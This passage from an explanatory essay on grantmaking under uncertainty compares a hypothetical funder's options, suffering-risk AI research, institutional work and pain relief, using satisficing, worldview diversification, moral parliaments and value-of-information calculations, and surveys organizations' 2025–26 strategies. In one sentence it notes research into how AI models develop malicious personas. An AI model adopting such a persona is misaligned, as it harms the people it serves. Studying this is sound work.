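Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a deeper version of the objection. Saying that an option is satisfactory on most of the allowed probability assignments requires giving the assignments weights. If the weights are probabilities, the assignments can be averaged into a single set of probabilities. In the funder's case, giving every division equal weight produces an average probability of one in three for each scenario. The targeted programme then spares about 3 × 10^8 years in expectation and the broad one about 7 × 10^7. The funder therefore seems to have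 precise probabilities after all, and the targeted programme, which the funder would reject by satisficing, does better on them.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this problem by arguing that the weights count as probabilities only if exactly one of the assignments is correct and the funder does not know which. Some philosophers believe that when evidence is incomplete, the right response is the whole set of assignments, and no single one is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also think counting scenarios in this way is harder to defend, because exactly one scenario will happen.

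Sometimes the funder can choose between programmes without weighting the scenarios. At a threshold of 10^7, the broad programme is satisfactory in every scenario where the targeted programme is, and in one more. It therefore ranks higher under any weighting that gives every scenario some weight. Weights matter only when each programme succeeds in a scenario where the other fails.

### Whether anyone can check the judgement

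A second worry is that it is hard to tell whether broad work succeeds. Researchers can test whether a bargaining method reduces conflict between today's AI systems, but it is much harder to show that a grant made political institutions more stable, because many other people and events affect them.

Efforts to make people care about more kinds of beings are an example. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks such concern is probably a key factor in how well the long-term future goes, but warns that promoting it could backfire. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, a reader asked whether anyone had made estimates to confirm that the benefits outweigh this danger, and Baumann replied that he was fairly optimistic. His optimism may be justified, but it is an informed opinion and doesn't test whether the benefits are greater.

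Supporters of broad work can point out that targeted work faces the same problem at the last step, because a successful experiment with today's AI systems doesn't show that a catastrophe centuries from now has become less likely. They can also test parts of their own case. DiGiovanni, following MacAskill, looks for changes that depend on what people do in the near term and then persist. Historians can study whether similar past reforms would have happened anyway and how long they lasted.

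The most serious practical objection is that vague criteria let people fund whatever they already like. Karnofsky acknowledges that cluster thinkers often can't explain how they weigh their perspectives. They may accept every step of an argument and still give its conclusion little weight, so the person making the argument has no specific objection to answer. He suggests asking how uncertain the argument is and whether separate lines of reasoning support it, since better evidence on either point should change a cluster thinker's mind.

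He also argues that calculations allow much of the same freedom, because people have to guess the most important inputs. The example funder's advisers could justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient removable share. But a calculation at least shows where the guess is, so a critic can replace it and see how the result changes. A qualitative case needs to give critics the same opportunity.

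### What a qualitative case has to specify

"Supporting stable institutions is robustly good" is too vague to criticize. The table uses invented details to show what a supporter of the broad programme could say instead.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition and the measure of progress | Rival parties accept election results more often in ten countries |
| The pathways it affects, and those it does not | Makes wars and dictatorships less likely, but does nothing about wild animals on other planets |
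| Why the change would not happen anyway, and why it would last | No other funder supports the election courts, and similar courts have survived changes of government |
| The most plausible way to backfire | Stable governments protect a majority that is indifferent to digital minds |
| The alternatives and the scenarios | Pain relief and the targeted programme, in the same three scenarios |
| The decision rule | Spare at least 10^7 years in as many scenarios as possible |
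| What would end the funding | No improvement in disputed elections after six years |

The funder should choose the decision rule before filling in the figures, because each of the three programmes ranks first under at least one rule. The supporter should also explain why 10^7 years is good enough and 10^6 is not, since that choice alone excludes pain relief.

A critic can now dispute a specific claim. Suppose the critic shows that election courts would do little about pathways other than war and dictatorship, so that the broad programme would spare only 10^6 years if the danger came from elsewhere. The broad programme would then reach the threshold only in the scenario where the targeted programme also reaches it, and the funder would no longer have a reason to prefer the broad programme under the chosen rule.

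## Dividing money and research effort

The programme that ranks first under the funder's chosen rule may not be the best use of all $10 million. The comparisons so far were between whole programmes, but the funder can also fund part of one, and the first $1 million spent on a programme often does more good than the tenth.

### When extra money does less good

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky roughly estimated this decline for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He guessed that once a funder has paid for the best opportunities in causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He thought returns declined far less for cash transfers to poor people.

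In Karnofsky's example, a funder has ten options, and one is five times as good as each of the others. A tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary option and 5 in the best one, but returns diminish, so spending the whole budget on one option does only twice as much good as spending a tenth of it there. Dividing the budget equally therefore produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best option produces 2 × 5 = 10. If the best option were a million times as good as the others, concentrating would produce 2 million units and dividing equally 1,000,009. Karnofsky accepts that his argument for dividing the budget works only when the options have reasonably similar expected values.

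The funder in the example can use the same rule to divide its budget. Suppose that spending ten times as much on the targeted programme does twice as much good, while pain relief does good in proportion to the money spent on it. The best division then depends on the expected number of years of severe suffering that the targeted programme would prevent if it received all $10 million.

| Expected years spared with all $10 million | Best amount for the targeted programme | Best amount for pain relief |
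|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | $3 | Almost everything |
| 10^5 | $67,000 | $9.93 million |
| 10^6 | $1.8 million | $8.2 million |
| 2 × 10^6 | $4.8 million | $5.2 million |
| 3.3 × 10^6 or more | $10 million | Nothing |

When the two programmes tie at 10^6 years, the best mixture spares about 1.4 × 10^6 years, so the funder gains 40% by dividing the money. However, each programme gets at least $1 million only if the estimate lies between about 0.7 and 3.1 million years. That range spans less than one order of magnitude, while the advisers' estimates span ten. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to divide the money near the break-even point, but they do little to limit the effect of a very large estimate, and the division still depends almost entirely on the probability of a suffering catastrophe.

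### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

The funder can limit the influence of an estimate by dividing the budget before comparing programmes. In worldview diversification, for example, a funder sets aside substantial money for each of several worldviews it finds plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about morality, facts and methods that favours a particular kind of giving.

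Karnofsky's clearest example compares malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. He put the cost of saving a year of human life at about $100. One dollar spent on campaigns could spare 200 hens from cages, and if each hen's life becomes 25% better for two years, that is worth 100 years of hen life. Someone who values hens and humans equally will find the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets, while someone who thinks hens cannot suffer in a way that matters will see no value in the campaigns. More research on nets or cages would not settle this disagreement.

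Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and an outlook that extends moral concern to animals. The funder generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without converting all their results into one measure. It acknowledges that this approach will not do the most good by any single standard, but accepts this because it doubts that such different values can be measured on a common scale, a view it calls controversial.

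Karnofsky also defends the practice as a fair agreement. People with different values who do not yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with far more money will give some of it to the others' causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth for their own cause still does half as much good there, and everyone else gains a great deal.

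Suppose the example funder gives $6 million to an outlook centred on people alive now and $4 million to one centred on the long-term future. The advisers' probabilities then affect only how the funder spends the $4 million. Even if the estimated benefit of the targeted programme rose a millionfold, the programme could receive no more than $4 million. If the estimate fell a millionfold, that money might go to the broad programme or to preventing extinction, but the pain-relief budget would not change.

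Dividing the budget between worldviews protects pain relief from a speculative number, but the size of each share is also hard to justify. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews. A funder who counted "preventing extinction" and "preventing future suffering" as separate outlooks might give the long-term future twice as much as one who counted them together. The probability must also still have some effect on the division, since an outlook centred on far-future catastrophes should lose credibility if those catastrophes turn out to be nearly impossible.

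The advice is meant for large funders. Karnofsky thinks it makes no sense for a person who gives $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. A small donor will rarely exhaust the best opportunities in a cause, and other donors are already funding the alternatives.

### Moral parliaments

A moral parliament is a way for one person to compromise between several moral views. The person imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence (how likely the person thinks it is to be right), and the delegates negotiate a budget. Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that simulates these negotiations.

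The outcome depends heavily on the method of agreement. Suppose the funder has 60% credence in a view that values only pain relief and 40% in a view that values only the targeted programme.

- *Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* puts both views on one scale and weights them by credence. If a dollar for the targeted programme is more than 1.5 times as good on its view as a dollar of pain relief is on the other, the targeted programme gets everything.
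- *Nash bargaining* raises each view's score to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. If *x* is the share of the budget that goes to pain relief, the best division makes x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 as large as possible. The answer is x = 0.6, so pain relief gets $6 million and the targeted programme $4 million.

If an adviser raises the probability of catastrophe a thousandfold, the result under Nash bargaining is multiplied by the same factor for every possible division, so the best division does not change. Under the other method, the increase could move the whole budget. It affects Nash bargaining only if it changes how some delegates rank the possible divisions, for example if those who care about the future come to prefer another programme.

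Rethink Priorities uses this kind of method to advise donors. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, along with Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends a division based on the user's own beliefs. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes four steps:

1. The researchers simulate each charitable fund's effects thousands or millions of times.
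2. They, or the quiz user, describe several worldviews and give each a credence. A worldview includes attitudes to risk and weights for different kinds of benefit.
3. The model scores every fund under every worldview.
4. Six aggregation methods, including the two above, each turn the scores into a budget, and the model takes a weighted average of the six.

The model allocates the money $2 million at a time and accounts for diminishing returns by lowering a fund's cost-effectiveness as the fund receives more.

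The published inputs do not include a probability of a suffering catastrophe. Rethink Priorities (2026) scored the funds for global catastrophic risks by the expected years of life they save, so a grant that prevented future misery without saving lives would get no credit for it. Rethink Priorities could add another measure, but the result would also depend on how each worldview weights effects in different periods, one of which covers effects more than 500 years away. Each worldview has two factors between 0 and 1 for each period. One accounts for effects fading, and the other for uncertainty about whether effects are good or bad. If a worldview sets either factor to zero for a period, a catastrophe in that period gets no weight, however likely it is.

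Rethink Priorities warns that several inputs are informed guesses and that reasonable changes to them can shift how the budget is finally divided. For example, nobody knows how to split the total extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear threats, yet small changes in these shares can move a large part of the budget.

### Comparative advantage

Researchers are harder to move between programmes than money is, because they have different strengths. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which can outweigh a difference in importance between two problems.

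Comparative advantage concerns what each person gives up by choosing one task over another. In an invented example, two researchers could each spend a year on either kind of work.

| Researcher | Studies of how AI systems bargain | Trials of pain treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both trials and bargaining studies. But each trial she runs means two fewer bargaining studies, while each trial Ben runs means only one fewer. If the funder wants some of each, Ben should run the trials.

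The probability of a suffering catastrophe helps determine how much a bargaining study is worth. If a study is worth less than half a trial, both researchers should run trials, and if it is worth more than one trial, both should do studies. Only between those values should they divide the work by comparative advantage. That range is narrow when estimates of a study's value span many orders of magnitude. But if the funder has already fixed how much of each kind of work to support, comparative advantage determines who does what, regardless of the probability.

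The Center on Long-Term Risk guide considers the argument that preventing extinction should come first because people are unsure what matters and humanity must survive for them to work it out. DiGiovanni replies that this does not necessarily favour work on extinction risks from AI for someone with a comparative advantage in reducing suffering risks. He adds that in many futures with suffering catastrophes, human values no longer control what happens, so later reflection would come too late.

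### What organizations do

Four organizations besides Rethink Priorities show how people make these decisions in practice. None of the five cites a numerical probability of a suffering catastrophe when explaining its choices in 2025 and 2026.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works specifically on suffering risks from AI. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the center asked for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep a year's spending in reserve. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. Its executive director had stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two people who took over left in August.

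During 2025 it narrowed its research mainly to how AI models develop malicious personas and to safe Pareto improvements. These improvements are bargaining methods that aim to make conflict between AI systems less harmful without leaving any side worse off. It also studies when such work might backfire and which developments would show that it is safe to act.

The center may not need a probability for these choices. If two projects address the same catastrophe, its probability multiplies the value of both and cancels out of the comparison. The researchers need to know which project removes more of the risk and whether either could add to it. An outside donor comparing the center with a hospital does need the probability, or some substitute for it.

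The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) is even smaller. Its annual budget had been around $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 the following year after growing from three people to seven, many of them part-time. It estimated its funding gap at $150,000 or more. Its appeal for support was addressed to people who share its moral priority and relied more on values than on a forecast.

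Together, the two centers were seeking about $550,000, or 5.5% of the example funder's budget. The funder could meet both requests in full and still have more than $9 million for pain relief. A small field can therefore quickly run out of immediate uses for money, although the Center for Reducing Suffering said it could use more later, and there are other possible recipients. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* records a funding shortfall that made its 2023 budget significantly smaller than the previous year's, so a donor cannot assume that others will provide the money.

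80,000 Hours made the largest change of direction when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence. It thought such systems could plausibly arrive within a decade and that people could still influence them before governments settled the laws and norms. In June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed suffering risks among its "emerging priorities", which it described as more speculative problems that could become critical as AI develops.

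In its profile of suffering risks, 80,000 Hours says that it does not know how likely these risks are, but guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. This is part of its reason for focusing more on extinction. The comparison can help someone choose between the two problems, but it does not provide the numerical probability needed to calculate an expected number of victims. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says that it considers expected value important but does not take the calculations literally.

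Coefficient Giving operates on a much larger scale. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. According to the letter, this was because more capable AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so the field now lacked money and skilled people more than good research ideas. Coefficient Giving also helps fund the Center on Long-Term Risk.

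Coefficient Giving's largest change in 2026 shows diminishing returns. In July, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the organisation's funding for GiveWell's recommended health programmes would rise from $175 million to $1 billion. To spend that much, Coefficient Giving lowered the standard for its health and wellbeing grants from a year of healthy life for about every $50 to one for every $100. The main reason was that it expected other funders to bring much more money to these programmes later, so it wanted to save lives while that was still cheaper and help charities grow in time to use the money.

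Coefficient Giving also wanted the last dollar it gives through GiveWell to do about as much good as the last dollar it spends on its other health work. If one did more good than the other, Coefficient Giving could help more people by moving money to the better use. Its estimates are reliable enough to attempt this between health programmes, but it still divides the budget between worldviews by judgement.

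### What a study is worth

The example funder could spend part of the $10 million on finding out more before giving away the rest. Suppose the targeted programme is equally likely to spare 2 × 10^7 years of severe suffering or almost none, and the funder cannot tell which from what it already knows. The programme's expected value is 10^7 years, so a funder who maximizes expected value chooses it over pain relief, which spares 10^6 years.

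A perfect study would reveal the truth. Half the time, the funder would learn that the targeted programme works and would fund it. The other half, the funder would switch to pain relief. The expected result is

0.5 × 2 × 10^7 + 0.5 × 10^6 = 1.05 × 10^7

which is 5% more than without the study. If good results are proportional to spending, the study is worth paying for only if it costs less than about $480,000, or just under 5% of the budget.

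Changing the payoff changes the value of the study. In each row below, the targeted programme still has an even chance of working.

| Years spared if it works | Best choice without a study | Expected years without a study | Expected years with perfect information | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^12 | Targeted | 10^12 | 10^12 + 5 × 10^5 | $5 |
| 2 × 10^7 | Targeted | 10^7 | 1.05 × 10^7 | $480,000 |
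| 2 × 10^6 | Tie | 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^6 | $3.3 million |
| 1.2 × 10^6 | Pain relief | 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^6 | $910,000 |
| 10^6 or fewer | Pain relief | 10^6 | 10^6 | Nothing |

Research is most valuable at the break-even point, because either programme might turn out to be the wrong choice and the funder has no reason to prefer one over the other. In the first three rows, the study adds the same 5 × 10^5 years, because half the time it leads the funder to move the money from a programme that does nothing to one that spares 10^6 years. But the money for the study comes out of the targeted programme, so each dollar spent on it loses more expected benefit as that programme's possible payoff grows. At a possible payoff of 2 × 10^12, even a small study loses more expected benefit than it could add.

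A real study will also make mistakes. Suppose that, in the main example, it gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it reports that the targeted programme fails, the programme still has a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 4 × 10^6 years. That is four times the value of pain relief, so the funder would still choose the programme. The study must be more than 95% accurate before it could change the decision, and at 97% accuracy it raises the expected value of the funder's choice by only 2%.

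Research into whether a programme could do harm is worth much more. Suppose the targeted programme adds 10^7 years of suffering when it goes wrong. Its expected value drops to 5 × 10^6, which is still higher than that of pain relief, but perfect information would raise the expected value to 1.05 × 10^7. The funder could reasonably spend up to $5.2 million to get that information. This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's decision to study how its own projects might backfire, even though that work prevents no suffering directly.

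Other funders can use the findings too. If ten funders each had $10 million and faced the original choice, a perfect study would be worth up to about $4.8 million to them together. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case for having some people explore unfamiliar problems, because others can follow if the work looks promising. Yet Rethink Priorities estimates that effective altruists spent only 2% of their priority-setting effort in 2025 on comparing opportunities across causes.

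The $5 figure is not a good reason to stop checking large estimates, because it depends on the funder being right about the payoff and the even odds, and on expected value being the right rule. A funder who insisted on at least a 90% chance of sparing 10^6 years would choose pain relief without a study but could switch after a favourable result, and so might pay far more than $5 for the study.

### A procedure for the grantmaker

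A grantmaker considering something like the targeted programme could proceed as follows.

1. Before asking for estimates, divide the budget between outlooks and choose a decision rule. Work out the break-even point, which for the targeted programme is a difference made of 10^-14.
2. Write down the catastrophe's probability, the removable share and the scale as separate ranges, with a source and date for each. Ask the five questions about any stated number. Record the chance that the programme backfires and how much money it can use before its results decline.
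3. Calculate the expected value, apply at least one rule that limits tiny probabilities, and compare the programmes in several scenarios. If every method favours the same programme, fund it. If they disagree, follow the rule chosen at the start and write down which assumption caused the disagreement.
4. Stop refining the estimate when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, or when the next study would cost more than it could add. If the range covers both sides and no affordable study would narrow it, leave it as a range.
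5. Set a date for a review. Bring it forward if someone finds a new way for the programme to backfire, a test of its mechanism fails, another large funder enters the field, or the grantee cannot spend the money well.

Some habits suggest that people are using the number to defend a decision they have already made:

- An applicant reports only the top of a range. "Up to a trillion years of suffering spared" is true of the targeted programme, but the lowest estimate is a hundred years.
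- An applicant gives the probability of the catastrophe, such as 10%, instead of the difference made.
- A reviewer discounts one programme heavily for uncertainty and accepts a rival's estimate as it stands.
- Someone changes the decision rule or the threshold after seeing which programme came first.
- The estimate moves by several orders of magnitude between drafts, crossing the break-even point, and the recommended grant stays the same.
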